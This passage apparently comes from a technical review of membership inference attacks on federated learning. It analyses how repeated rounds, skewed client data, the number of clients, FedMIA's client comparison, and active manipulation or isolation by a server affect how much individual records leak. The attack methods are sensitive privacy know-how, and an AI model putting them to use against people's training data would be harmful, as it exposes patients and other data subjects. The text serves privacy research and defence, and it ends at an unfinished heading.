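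Finally, the attack needs many effective dimensions. If D's gradients varied in only 1,000 independent directions, the separation would be one standard deviation and the best accuracy 69.1%, no matter how many parameters the network had. Li and colleagues found that their attack became more effective when they made a network larger without changing its basic design. The weak results on the image generator are also consistent with this, because clients shared embeddings (short lists of numbers that act as prompts) instead of a full model. But the task was also different, so the number of dimensions may not be the only reason.

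### What repetition adds to an average

Seeing a client's data used many times can help an attacker a great deal or not at all, and both extremes occur with the plain average. A typical patient with 1,000 independent measurements has a leakage score $m$ of 1 in the average of D's 1,000 patients.

Suppose D publishes this average every round but adds fresh random noise each time. The noise has nine times the average's own variance, as it would if D added noise with nine times the data's variance to every patient's record before averaging. An attacker who averages $R$ releases divides the noise variance by $R$, which gives

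$$m_R = \frac{1}{1 + 9/R}.$$

| Releases seen | Leakage score | Best accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 56.3% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| 81 | 0.9 | 68.2% | 1.6% |
| Average without noise | 1 | 69.1% | 1.8% |

The score never exceeds 1, because the attacker is only recovering the original average more precisely. Repetition doesn't reduce the attacker's uncertainty about who D's other patients are, since they are the same people every time.

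Without noise, even the second release adds no information, because the first is enough to work out D's average. In the simple model of local training, five passes move D's copy 63% of the way from the global model to D's average. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and D returns 0.60, a server that knows the training settings can calculate that D's average is about 0.37.

At the other extreme, each round reveals something new. Suppose D has 4,000 independent measurements for each patient and publishes the averages of a different 1,000 in each of four rounds. Each release has a score of 1, so the scores add up to $m = 4$. The best accuracy rises from 69.1% after one round to 84.1% after four, and the share of members found rises from 1.8% to 13.8%.

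One formula covers both cases. Let $m_1$ be the score from a single round and $\rho$ the correlation between the chance variation in any two rounds. If all rounds are equally informative,

$$m_R = \frac{R\,m_1}{1+(R-1)\rho}.$$

In the noisy case, $m_1$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1. When the rounds are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the score grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If $m_1$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the score is 1.6 after four rounds and never exceeds 2, however many rounds there are.

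Real training lies between these extremes. The client uses the same records in every round, so a non-member who resembles several of D's patients will repeatedly look like a member, which raises the correlation. But as the model's parameters change, a record's gradient becomes a different function of the record. Early in training it may depend mainly on whether a scan shows a tumour, and later on details that few other patients share. Later rounds therefore add some new information, but less when the parameters stop moving or the record's gradient becomes very small.

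### More rounds or later rounds?

Nasr and colleagues name repeated updates on the same data as a key reason their attacking server succeeded. They tested this on AlexNet and CIFAR100 by varying which training passes the server observed. *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning* (Zari, Xu and Neglia, 2021) later repeated the test with an attack that needs far fewer computing resources. In both studies, clients sent their models after every pass, so each pass was also a round.

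| Passes observed | Nasr and colleagues | Zari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 57.4% | 64.0% |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 76.5% | 82.2% |
| 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| 100, 150, 200, 250, 300 | 85.1% | 89.5% |

In each round it observes, Zari and colleagues' attacker saves only the probability that the client's model gives to a record's correct label. A small neural network then learns to tell members from non-members by how these probabilities vary across rounds. For AlexNet, the attack network took up about 1 MB, compared with 1,053 MB for the earlier one, and needed about 200,000 times fewer operations. The attacker had to know 2,000 of the client's training records in advance; Nasr and colleagues' attacker also needed some.

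Zari and colleagues' attack used fewer computing resources than Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack but did better on photographs, which is another sign that the gradient attack's network didn't make full use of its information. On shopping records, Zari and colleagues' attack did worse, scoring 60.1% against 72.4%. Zari and colleagues trained their own target models and compared their results with the published figures for the gradient attack, so small differences could come from the models.

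Every row of the table has five observations, so seeing more rounds can't explain the increase from 57.4% to 85.1%. The rows differ in how late the rounds are and how far apart. Nasr and colleagues attribute the increase to lateness, because early passes teach the model general features, while later ones teach it the outliers, which reveal more about individual records. Their stand-alone AlexNet supports this explanation, since one observation of the finished model gave an accuracy of 75.1%, far higher than five observations of a federated client in its first 25 passes.

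Models from later rounds are also more overfitted. Zari and colleagues' final AlexNet correctly classified 99% of its training pictures but only 36% of new ones. Guessing "member" whenever the model classified a picture correctly would have been 81.5% accurate, without gradients or other rounds. The same guess is 77.5% accurate against the stand-alone AlexNet, which had more training data. Stronger overfitting could therefore account for about four of the ten points that parameter access left unexplained, if Nasr and colleagues' federated models overfitted as much as Zari and colleagues' later version. Zari and colleagues note that the operator could have stopped training earlier, which would have made both attacks less accurate.

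In the same paper, increasing the number of observed rounds from five to 30 raised the attack's accuracy on shopping records only from 60.1% to 62.3%. On AlexNet, an attacker who saw the last ten rounds was 87.9% accurate, compared with 89.5% for one who saw five rounds spread between the 100th and the 300th. The learning rate in the last ten rounds was a hundredth of its starting value, so those ten models were probably almost identical. These are small differences between single reported figures, but they fit the calculation for averages, in which near-copies add little.

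A cleaner test would keep the last observed round fixed. An experimenter could attack a client's 300th model alone, then add the 296th to the 299th, and then replace those four with the 100th, 150th, 200th and 250th. Adding the four models would show how much extra observations help the attack, and replacing them would show how much it helps to spread the observations out. Moving the whole set earlier would show the effect of how late in training the models are observed.

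*FedMIA* varied the number of rounds. On AlexNet, the success of its own attack and of the averaged cosine test rose quickly for most of the first 200 rounds, then fell slightly. *FedMIA* suggests that later rounds gave less useful information. The success levels in this experiment don't match the main results, which are higher after 300 rounds, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

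The fall probably comes from giving every round the same weight. The extra rounds can't have protected anyone, because an attacker can always ignore them. Suppose each of 200 independent rounds separates members from non-members by 0.1 standard deviations. Averaging the rounds separates them by 1.41 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 76.0%. If the attacker also includes 100 rounds that contain no signal, the separation falls to 1.15 and the accuracy to 71.8%. A test that gave those 100 rounds no weight would restore the accuracy to 76.0%.

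Judging each record by its most suspicious round doesn't solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues prove that any record flagged by their averaged test would also be flagged in at least one single round, because an average can't exceed its largest value. But with 300 independent rounds and a false positive rate of 0.1% in each, about 26% of non-members would also be flagged at least once by chance.

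### Following a record through training

Many attacks now track how a record's loss or predicted probability changes over the rounds instead of using a single value. Bai and colleagues call these trend-based attacks. In the simplest one they describe, the attacker counts the rounds in which the total loss on one person's records fell, and guesses "member" if the count is high enough. Another attack, for models that return only a label, tracks how hard it is to change the label by altering the input slightly.

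Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, infer membership from the slope of the loss or the output across rounds, which requires no attack network. For example, a patient with an unusual tumour might have a loss that falls from 2.0 to 1.2 over five rounds because D is training on that patient's scan, while a more ordinary patient who is in nobody's data has a loss of 0.3 throughout. A test on the final loss would wrongly pick the second patient as the member because that patient's loss is lower, but the slope would point to the first.

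The early rounds give the attacker a rough idea of how difficult a record is before the model has fitted it closely. This can substitute for the record-specific threshold in the proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues, which outsiders usually have to estimate by training shadow models. The substitute is imperfect because the model improves on everybody's records at first, and a non-member's loss may also fall late in training if the record is of a type that is slow to learn.

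One widely cited attack of this kind contained a programming error. Gu and colleagues (2022) tracked the model's confidence in each record's correct label over the rounds and reported outstanding results. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025), in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*, obtained the code and found that it shuffled the records separately for each round, so a series meant to follow one record mixed the confidence values of several. They rewrote the attack from scratch and got lower, but still high, success rates.

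In the experiments, three clients with 10,000 records each trained for five local passes per round, over ten rounds for the CIFAR-100 photographs and 20 for the Purchase100 shopping records. The attackers knew none of the target's training records and learned from shadow models. Averaged over ten runs, the passive server's attack accuracy was 87% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Purchase100. A passive client's was 74% and 67%.

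The server and the client saw the same number of rounds, so the difference between their results is better evidence about attribution than about repetition. Seeing a client's own model instead of the average added about 13 points on the photographs but only three on the shopping records. The comparison is imperfect because the client used its own model as the shadow model and tried to identify members of both other clients' datasets at once. Even so, the gap on the photographs is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about one point.

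Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez also propose tracking the length of the last layer's gradient. On the shopping records, the difference between members and non-members grew with every round, as in Nasr and colleagues' experiment. The measure also works for models that predict a quantity, such as a patient's age, which have no class probabilities to track.

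## How differences between clients' data change the leakage

Nasr and colleagues gave every client a random share of the data, so differences between clients cannot explain the extra leakage they measured. In experiments that did vary the clients' data, attacks that link a record to a particular client usually did better as the clients' label mixes diverged, but much of that improvement came from recognising what kind of data the client held. Such differences sometimes help and sometimes hinder an attacker who has to tell a client's training records from similar records that the client never used.

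### How skew could help an attacker

When clients' data differ, their local models drift apart during a round, because each moves towards the parameters that fit its own client's records. The hospital averages show a weakness in the usual argument that a model trained on such narrow data overfits.

Suppose hospital D's patients come from a population whose mean is at a squared distance of 3,000 from the overall mean, while the other three hospitals share a different population. D's copy of the model starts the round at the overall mean, and five local passes move it 63% of the way to the average of D's training patients. Its expected loss is then about 1,140 higher on a random patient from the whole federation than on D's training patients, but only 1.27 higher on a new patient from D. The 1.27 gap would be the same if the hospitals' patients did not differ.

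The smaller gap reflects what D's copy has learned about individual patients, and the rest of the larger gap reflects the difference between hospitals. Hu and colleagues measured overfitting with one test set for all clients, so their measure combines both effects. They found that it rose with label skew and concluded that non-IID data is the main cause of overfitting in local models. Part of that rise may be because the local models did badly on classes that were rare in their training data.

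If the model is a neural network, drift could still expose individuals. Averaging pulls D's model back towards the other hospitals' models and may undo some of its fit to particular scans. D would then have to relearn those scans in the next round, which would give them large gradients again.

A rare record is also easier to detect because there are few similar records to mask its effect. Suppose D publishes a separate average for each diagnosis, with 1,000 independent measurements per patient. If 950 patients have one diagnosis and 50 have another, a typical patient in the large group has a leakage score of 1.05, and the best attack is right 69.6% of the time. In the small group, the score is 20 and the attack is right 98.7% of the time. A classifier's parameters for a class similarly depend heavily on that class's records, so a client with few examples of a class may expose those examples.

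Finally, a client's update can reveal its label mix. Most classifiers have a bias for each class, a parameter that raises or lowers that class's score for every input. By the last-layer formula, the bias's average gradient over a client's records is the model's average probability for the class minus the share of records in that class. Before training, a model meant to tell tumour scans from healthy ones gives each class a probability of about 0.5. If 80% of D's scans show tumours, the gradient for "tumour" is about 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the server can work out the 80% from that. An attacker who knows the mix can rule out records whose label D doesn't have.

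### How skew could protect records

Skew can also reduce a record's leakage by putting more similar records in the same client's data. Suppose the federation has 1,000 patients with a certain disease. If they are spread in proportion to the hospitals' sizes, D has 100 of them, and a typical patient's record has a leakage score of 10 in D's average for that disease. The best attack is then right 94.3% of the time. If D is a specialist centre that treats all 1,000, the score falls to 1 and the attack's accuracy to 69.1%.

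A model can also generalise easily on a narrow local task. If all of D's scans show tumours, a model that always predicts "tumour" has almost no loss on any of D's patients, whether or not it trained on them. The gradients shrink before the model has learned anything about individual scans. The model is useless for diagnosis, but its loss reveals little about which of D's patients it trained on.

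Skew can also slow training. When local models move in different directions, their changes partly cancel in the server's average, so the global model may fit everybody's records less closely. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (Yuca, Internò and colleagues, 2026) compared FedAvg with FedLEx, a method designed for skewed data. At α = 0.1, FedAvg's accuracy was lower than FedLEx's by 18.7 percentage points on German traffic signs and 28.8 points on Belgian ones. Because FedAvg's model had learned so much less, it had probably memorised less too.

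Poor convergence cannot be the only reason that differences between clients' data can reduce leakage. In the experiment by Thakkar and colleagues, models trained with FedAvg memorised far fewer planted phrases when the data was grouped by user than when it was shuffled, though the models were about equally accurate.

### Which non-member is the alternative?

A membership test checks whether a record was in the training data or another record was there in its place. When clients' data differs, the result depends on where that other record would have come from.

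Suppose we average the data of all 10,000 patients, each with 1,000 independent measurements. Each measurement has a variance of 1 among patients of the same hospital, and the hospitals' sizes are fixed. One patient of hospital D lies at a squared distance of 4,000 from the overall mean but only 1,000 from the mean of D's population. The leakage score is the squared distance divided by 10,000, so it is 0.4 if measured from the overall mean and 0.1 if measured from the mean of D's population.

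| Who would otherwise have been in the data | Squared distance | Leakage score | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person from all the hospitals | 4,000 | 0.4 | 62.4% |
| Another person from hospital D's population | 1,000 | 0.1 | 56.3% |

The patient and the published average are the same in both rows. In the first row, three quarters of the score comes from the distance between D's population and the overall mean. That part of the score is evidence that the data included someone like D's patients, but not necessarily this patient.

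The confusion can be much worse when the server receives D's own average. Suppose the server has the overall mean but not the mean of D's population. It takes the inner product of two deviations from the overall mean, that of D's average and that of the patient's record, to check whether they point in the same direction. The result is about 3,000 for D's patients, with a standard deviation of 55, and about −333 for patients of the other hospitals, so the test separates the two groups almost perfectly.

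Being in the training data adds only 1 to the 3,000. If the non-members are other patients from D's population, the same test is right 50.4% of the time. If the server instead measured deviations from the mean of D's population, it would be right 69.1% of the time. A researcher who took the non-members from other hospitals could therefore report a nearly perfect attack that hardly detects membership.

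Both comparisons can matter. Linking a patient to D can be a serious breach in itself, but an insurer that already knows the patient attends D would need the harder test to learn whether the patient's record was used in training.

### Label leakage without membership leakage

Yuca and colleagues tested a server that infers only a client's labels. In FedLEx, each client first trains on its own data and sends the server the square of every parameter's change. The server combines these squares to guide later updates. The researchers simulated 120 clients, each with 300 traffic-sign pictures from one to four classes. They trained a standard classifier to predict each client's most common sign from its squared changes.

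The predictions were right 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with about 2% for guessing. The attack worked best when clients had few classes. Leaving out FedLEx's extra message would not remove this kind of leak, because an ordinary FedAvg server receives the changes themselves and could square them. The labels can be sensitive because the signs a car passes depend on where it drives.

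This test did not measure whether a particular picture was in a client's data. If a client replaced all 300 pictures with new ones that had the same labels, the right answer would stay the same, although the membership of every picture would have changed. Conversely, when all clients have the same label mix, there is no distinctive mix to discover, but their updates can still reveal individual records, as the cosine test showed on randomly divided data.

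Label leakage did not rise steadily with skew either. Yuca and colleagues found the highest accuracy at α = 0.2, and lower, similar accuracies at 0.1 and 0.3. The peak may be partly due to chance, since an accuracy of 70% measured on 120 clients has a standard error of about four percentage points. Even so, the result is a reason not to use α as a measure of leakage.

### How much could an attacker learn from labels alone?

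Hu and colleagues' source inference attack attributes a record to the client whose model has the lowest loss on it. The attack succeeded more often as label skew increased, even in FedSGD, where the server obtains each client's "local model" by applying that client's single gradient to the global model. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, its success rate rose from 17.6% at α = 100 to 28.5% at α = 1 and 58.3% at α = 0.1, where a smaller α means more skew.

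A client's model can't overfit much in one step. At α = 1, the global model's accuracy was 67.8% on training pictures and 64.5% on new ones. The more likely explanation is that a step computed mostly from deer pictures lowers the loss on all deer pictures.

A better benchmark than random guessing is an attacker who knows which client has the most pictures of each class and always guesses that client. If an experimenter divides each class among ten clients, drawing the shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, this attacker's success rate is the average largest share, which is about 12% at α = 100, 29% at α = 1 and 66% at α = 0.1.

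| Label skew | Labels alone (calculated) | FedSGD attack | FedAvg attack, ten local passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 100 | 12% | 17.6% | 51.1% |
| α = 1 | 29% | 28.5% | 55.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 66% | 58.3% | 62.5% |

The benchmark is approximate, partly because Hu and colleagues tested equal numbers of records from every client, however much data each had. With FedAvg and ten local passes, the attack's success rate rose as the label mixes became more skewed, but its lead over the benchmark shrank. It beat the benchmark by 39 points when the label mixes were nearly identical and by 27 points with moderate skew. With severe skew it did slightly worse than the benchmark, so labels could explain all of its success.

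Hu and colleagues' attack shows that a server can exploit skew without knowing the label mixes, which the attacker in the benchmark has to know. It does not show that skew makes a client's model reveal more about individual records.

### The non-members in FedMIA

Zhu and colleagues tested FedMIA, an attack that compares the target client's updates with those of other clients, on CIFAR-100 pictures divided at random and with increasing class skew (Dirichlet parameters of 10, 1 and 0.1). The share of members it found at a false positive rate of 0.1% tended to rise with skew. They suggest that inferring membership itself becomes easier when a client has only a few classes. They point out that if a client has just one class, an attacker can do well by looking at the label.

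Their choice of non-members makes this a serious problem. They used a tenth of the test set and a tenth of the other clients' training data as non-members. With ten clients, that comes to 1,000 test pictures and about 4,500 training pictures, so about four in five non-members came from other clients. This is harmless when the data are divided at random, since all the pictures then come from the same population. With skewed data, members and non-members have different label mixes before any training.

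In an extreme case, the target client would hold all 5,000 training pictures of ten classes and nothing else, so the other clients would have no pictures of those classes. Only about 100 of the 5,500 non-members would belong to the ten classes, and those 100 would all come from the test set. An attacker who guessed "member" for every picture in the ten classes would find all the members, with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

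That rate is above the 0.1% limit, but the labels would still make the limit much easier to meet. Suppose a test separates members from non-members of the same classes by one standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 0.1% among those non-members, it finds 1.8% of members. If the attacker first discards every picture from the other 90 classes, an overall limit of 0.1% allows five or six false alarms among all 5,500 non-members, which is 5.5% of the 100 that remain. At this looser threshold, the same test finds about 27% of members. The reported leakage would be 15 times as high, even though the model reveals no more about any picture.

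FedMIA compares clients, which can have a similar effect to discarding classes explicitly. If only one client has pictures of deer, its update will stand out from the others for any deer picture, including one from the test set. A fairer experiment would use non-members with the same label mix as the target client's data. CIFAR-100's test set has 100 pictures of each class, so the client with ten classes could be tested against 1,000 suitable non-members.

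### Recognising a person from records the model never saw

Sometimes an attack recognises the distribution of one person's data. In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could tell that a person's data had been used in training without having any of the records used. For example, a patient may have records at several hospitals, and an attacker may have a different scan of the same patient.

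The researchers used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters from 3,500 people. Half of these people were members. The researchers trained on half of each member's images, spread roughly evenly over 16 clients, and kept the other half for the attacker. The attacker computed the global model's loss on a person's images and guessed "member" if enough of the losses were low. The attacker set the threshold using 100 other people whose membership it knew.

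The attack was right about 82% of the time using only images the model had never trained on. It found 89% of the members, and 79% of the people it flagged were members. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.83, compared with 0.67 for labelling everyone a member. The score was still around 0.8 when the attacker knew the membership of only five people.

The model had evidently learned something about each person's handwriting that carried over to new examples. The attack also worked after as few as two rounds of training, before the model had overfitted. An attacker who had the exact training images did better, as expected if the model had also memorised individual images, but the difference was modest and even smaller in federated training.

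Recognising a person in this way can harm them as much as detecting one of their records. People can also be distinctive even when clients' data are much alike. Each writer's images were spread over all the clients, so the clients had similar data, yet the writers were easy to recognise. Suri and colleagues give the example of shoppers with very different habits who all use the same shops, so that every shop could have the same overall mix of purchases.

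In the experiment, a model trained centrally on the pooled images exposed people about as much as one trained with FedAvg, and both exposed them much more than models that the 16 clients trained alone. The increase here came from combining more of each person's data, whether or not the data moved to a central server.

The attack failed on a second dataset, lines from Shakespeare's plays, where each character counted as a person and the model predicted the next letter. Attacks were right 50% of the time with unseen lines and 51% with the exact training lines. Suri and colleagues suggest that the characters use letters in much the same way, which leaves little for an attack to recognise. That may be part of the explanation, but the model had also memorised little, since the attack failed even with the exact training lines.

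To vary one factor at a time, the researchers generated 720 artificial federations, in which each person's records came from a different normal distribution. The attack did no better than guessing in half of them and reached an F1 score of about 0.95 in others. It worked best with 1,000-dimensional records, large networks, at least 20 rounds of training and data in which the same values recurred, as in a person's shopping baskets. When each client held data on only ten people, the risk was higher with fewer people in total. With more people, their records are more likely to overlap, which makes each person harder to pick out.

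### When different clients get different models

Personalised federated learning responds to differences between clients by training more than one shared model. In the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), the server offers several models and each client trains the one with the lowest loss on its data. The server then averages the trained models within each group of clients that chose the same one. This helps a group whose data are unusual, but fewer people's records go into that group's model.

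In *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025) measured how the accuracy of membership inference varies with the size of a minority group of clients. They divided 50,000 handwritten digits evenly among 200 clients and rotated the images by different angles for the minority and the majority. When the minority made up 10% of clients, an attack with shadow models was 81% accurate against the minority's model and 51.5% accurate against the majority's. Accuracy against the minority's model fell to 63% when the minority made up 30% of clients, and to 52% when the groups were equal in size.

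If the clients sorted themselves as intended, the minority's model had 5,000 training images in the first case, 15,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third. In the third case the groups' images still differed, but the minority was no longer more exposed, which is good evidence that its risk came from the size of its training set. The difference in rotation mattered because it led the algorithm to split the data.

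Jung and colleagues then changed the algorithm so that clients could consider the attack's estimated accuracy when choosing a model. Some privacy-conscious clients left the minority group, and fewer clients ended up with more risk than they had said they would accept. Those who stayed were slightly more exposed, because each client that left took its records out of the minority's average, making the remaining records easier to detect. Averaged over the experiments, the attack on the minority's model was 79.1% accurate on the digits, compared with 76.1% under ordinary IFCA. Its accuracy also rose slightly on the two other image datasets.

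### Attacks that did worse on skewed data

The largest set of results against the usual claim comes from *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of active attacks. It introduced FedPoisonMIA, in which a malicious client trains the shared model on false labels for the records whose membership it wants to test. If another client has one of those records with the right label, that client's training tends to correct the model. The attacker therefore guesses that a record is a member when the model keeps classifying it correctly.

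The main experiments had ten clients, one of them malicious. For the non-IID version, Mo and colleagues sent half of each class to one group of clients and spread the rest over the others. On CIFAR-10, about half of a client's pictures therefore came from a single class. The table shows attack accuracy with FedAvg for FedPoisonMIA and for a passive attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an example correctly. STL10 also has photographs in ten classes, and FER2013 contains facial expressions.

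| Dataset | Passive, IID | Passive, non-IID | FedPoisonMIA, IID | FedPoisonMIA, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 57.0% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| STL10 | 61.7% | 59.3% | 90.0% | 81.7% |
| Texas100 | 64.3% | 61.6% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| FER2013 | 63.0% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 95.3% |

The full comparison covers five attacks on four datasets, with FedAvg and five defences. Attack accuracy was lower on non-IID data in 73 of the 120 pairs of results, higher in 42 and equal in five. Each accuracy figure is from the attack's best round, measured on 300 target records. An accuracy of 80% on 300 records has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The 12.7-point drop for FedPoisonMIA on CIFAR-10 is too large to be due to chance alone.

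Mo and colleagues suggest that clients with similar data send more consistent updates, which helps the attack. The passive results suggest that the model also overfits less when the data is non-IID. If half of the target records were members, the passive attacker's results on FER2013 imply that the model was 26 percentage points more accurate on members than on non-members with IID data, and 16 points more accurate with non-IID data. Across all the datasets and defences, the passive attack did worse on non-IID data in 18 of 24 comparisons and better in three. One would expect this if skew kept the global model from fitting its training data closely.

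Non-IID data did not always weaken the passive attack. With ten clients, the attack on Texas100 did worse on non-IID data in all six cases. When Mo and colleagues used 50 clients, ten of them malicious, it did 1.6 to 2.7 points better on non-IID data, with FedAvg and with every defence. In the same 50-client experiment, an attack that deliberately raises the model's loss on the target records still did worse on non-IID data every time.

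The size of the effect also changed with the share of clients taking part in each training round, which was 80% in the results above. When all clients took part, FedPoisonMIA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.7% with IID data and 78.0% with non-IID data, nearly halving the difference. Almost all of that change came from the IID result, even though the data distribution was the same.

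## How training together helps and hinders the attacker

Joint training mixes each client's records with other clients' records, which usually makes them harder to detect for anyone who sees only the combined model. But it also gives a server other clients to compare the target with, and it lets an attacker who takes part interfere with the training.

### How other clients dilute a record

Nasr and colleagues tested how the number of participants affects a passive client's attack on AlexNet trained on CIFAR100. The attack was 89.0% accurate with two participants, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. Their main results give 73.1% for four participants, but that difference of 3.6 points is much smaller than the fall of almost 22 points between two and five participants.

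The hospital averages show a similar decline. Suppose each client has 1,000 patients. After a client subtracts its own share, the remaining average covers 1,000 patients if there is one other client and 4,000 if there are four. The best attack's accuracy on a typical patient drops from 69.1% in the first case to 59.9% in the second, and the membership advantage roughly halves, from 0.38 to 0.20. In the AlexNet experiment, the advantage fell from 0.78 to 0.34.

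The AlexNet result does not isolate the effect of dilution, however, because the participants' sets of 30,000 photographs overlapped. If they drew these sets independently from the 50,000 training photographs, a photograph held by at least one of the other four participants would appear in about 2.5 of those four sets on average. About half of the five models in the average would then have trained on it, the same share as with two participants. Much of the decline may have come from the larger amount of data, because a model with more photographs to fit usually overfits less. The attacker's one partner in the smallest group held 30,000 photographs, while the four partners in the largest group held about 48,700 different photographs between them.

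Extra clients therefore dilute a record only if they add new records. If the original four hospitals' 10,000 patients were split evenly among ten hospitals, the combined average would not change, and neither would any patient's leakage score in it. But the server would receive ten averages over 1,000 patients each, so it could identify hospital A's former patients more easily.

### Other clients as a comparison group

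In every round, the clients' updates give a federated server a substitute for shadow models, because all the clients start from the same global model and train it in the same way on different data. If hospital D is the only one that could hold a particular scan, the other hospitals' updates show what an update looks like without it.

Zhu and colleagues based FedMIA on this idea. A full likelihood-ratio test would divide the probability of D's update if D had trained on the record by its probability if D had not. The server can't estimate the first probability, because it doesn't know which updates the record affected. If no two of the $K$ clients hold the same record, it can estimate the second from the other $K-1$ updates, because at least $K-2$ of them were computed without the record. FedMIA therefore uses a one-tailed test, which measures only how unusual D's update would be if D had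 not trained on the record.

The server first reduces each update to one number, $M$, such as the cosine between the update and the record's gradient. It takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $M$ over the other clients and assumes that values from clients without the record follow a normal distribution. The score for one round is

$$\hat\Lambda = \Phi\left(\frac{M_{\text{target}}-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

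which is the probability that a client without the record would produce a lower value. The server averages this score over all rounds and guesses "member" if the average is high enough. A second version of the attack uses the loss, for which low values suggest membership, so the test looks at the other tail.

Suppose a scan's gradient has a cosine of 0.018 with D's update, while its cosines with the other hospitals' updates have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004. D's value is two standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of 0.977. A second scan also has a cosine of 0.018 with D's update, but its score is only 0.60 because its mean cosine with the other hospitals' updates is nearly as high, at 0.017. A plain cosine test would treat the two scans alike.

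The table shows the share of members each test found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with ten clients and, for the classifiers, randomly divided data.

| Model and data | Loss over rounds | FedMIA with loss | Cosine averaged over rounds | FedMIA with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% | 67.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 16.8% | 57.4% | 44.0% | 68.7% |
| AlexNet, skin photographs | 22.8% | 48.2% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
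| ResNet18, skin photographs | 32.2% | 35.6% | 19.9% | 31.8% |
| Image generator, CIFAR-100 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Image generator, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

Comparing clients helped the attacker in every row, with both measurements, but mainly at low false positive rates. For AlexNet on skin photographs, FedMIA using the cosine found nearly three times as many members as the attack using the loss over rounds, but its AUC was lower (0.87 against 0.94).

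Part of the improvement may come from the choice of non-members. In the CIFAR-100 classification experiments, about 4,500 of the 5,500 non-members belonged to other clients' training data. For each of these, one of the nine comparison updates comes from a client that trained on the record. That update raises the mean and the standard deviation, which makes the target client's update look ordinary. Zhu and colleagues included a filter that should remove such updates by discarding any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. But with nine values, no value can be more than 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the filter could not remove anything in the ten-client experiments.

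If the other clients' records caused almost no false positives, nearly all the false positives that the 0.1% limit allows would have come from the 1,000 test pictures that no client held. The false positive rate for those pictures could then have been as high as 0.55%. FedMIA may therefore be better at identifying which client's data included a record than at detecting whether any client trained on it.

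The comparison also becomes unreliable when there are few clients, because a handful of values gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Even if the values are normally distributed, a threshold that the server sets to flag 0.1% of non-members in a single round would flag about 8% of them with four clients, 1.2% with ten and 0.4% with twenty. The experiments avoided this problem by measuring the false positive rate on known non-members, which a real attacker may not have.

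The attack should therefore improve as the number of clients grows, and Zhu and colleagues found that it did between two and 20 clients. Smaller datasets probably don't explain this. Twenty clients with separate CIFAR-100 data could hold at most 2,500 training pictures each, half the maximum for ten clients. But in another test, giving clients more data did not weaken the attack and even strengthened it on AlexNet. The comparison group can't be the whole explanation either, because the test based on the loss over rounds, which makes no use of other clients, also improved with more clients. Adding clients did not protect anyone from this server, although it can protect clients from one another.

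FedMIA depends on receiving individual updates, so secure aggregation blocks it. It also works less well if clients share records. If two hospitals hold the same scan, it affects both their updates, so neither stands out as much. If clients' data differ, an update can also stand out because of its client's label mix, as in the tests on skewed data.

### Provoking a response

An active attacker can make the shared model do worse on a chosen record and then watch whether other clients' training corrects the error, as FedPoisonMIA does. Someone who contributes data to a central database could also plant false records, but would not normally see how the model changes after every round.

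Nasr and colleagues tested this kind of manipulation by a server and by a client. They also tested isolation, in which the server stops sending one client the other clients' contributions, so that client effectively trains alone. The table gives the accuracy of the server's attack.

| Target model | Passive | Manipulation | Isolation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
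| CIFAR100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Texas100 | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% |

A client cannot isolate anyone, but manipulation raised the accuracy of its attack by 3.2 to 4.5 points, from 72.2% to 76.7% for DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues tested manipulation on 100 members and 100 non-members. An accuracy of 85% on 200 records has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so any single three-point gain could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to have produced gains for both kinds of attacker on all four models.

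Isolation undoes dilution because the client's model keeps what it has learned about individual records. In the simple model of local training, five passes produce a generalisation gap of 1.27 in hospital D's copy. Averaging normally removes most of this gap, so D starts each round almost afresh and its local gap never rises above about 1.3. If the server returns D's own model instead, each round continues from the last, and the gap grows to 1.73 after two rounds and 1.90 after three, close to its limit of 2.

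The results for Texas100 and Purchase100 fit this account. Without isolation, the passive server did worse on both datasets than the white-box attacker did on a stand-alone model, but with isolation it did slightly better than that attacker (69.3% against 68.3% on Texas100, and 75.3% against 73.4% on Purchase100). The isolated clients also had less training data than the stand-alone models, which could explain why the server outperformed the attacker instead of only matching it.

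In ordinary FedAvg, every client in a round receives the same global model. Clients could therefore detect isolation by comparing short digital fingerprints of the models they received, if they can communicate without relying on the server.

### Dishonest servers and disguised clients

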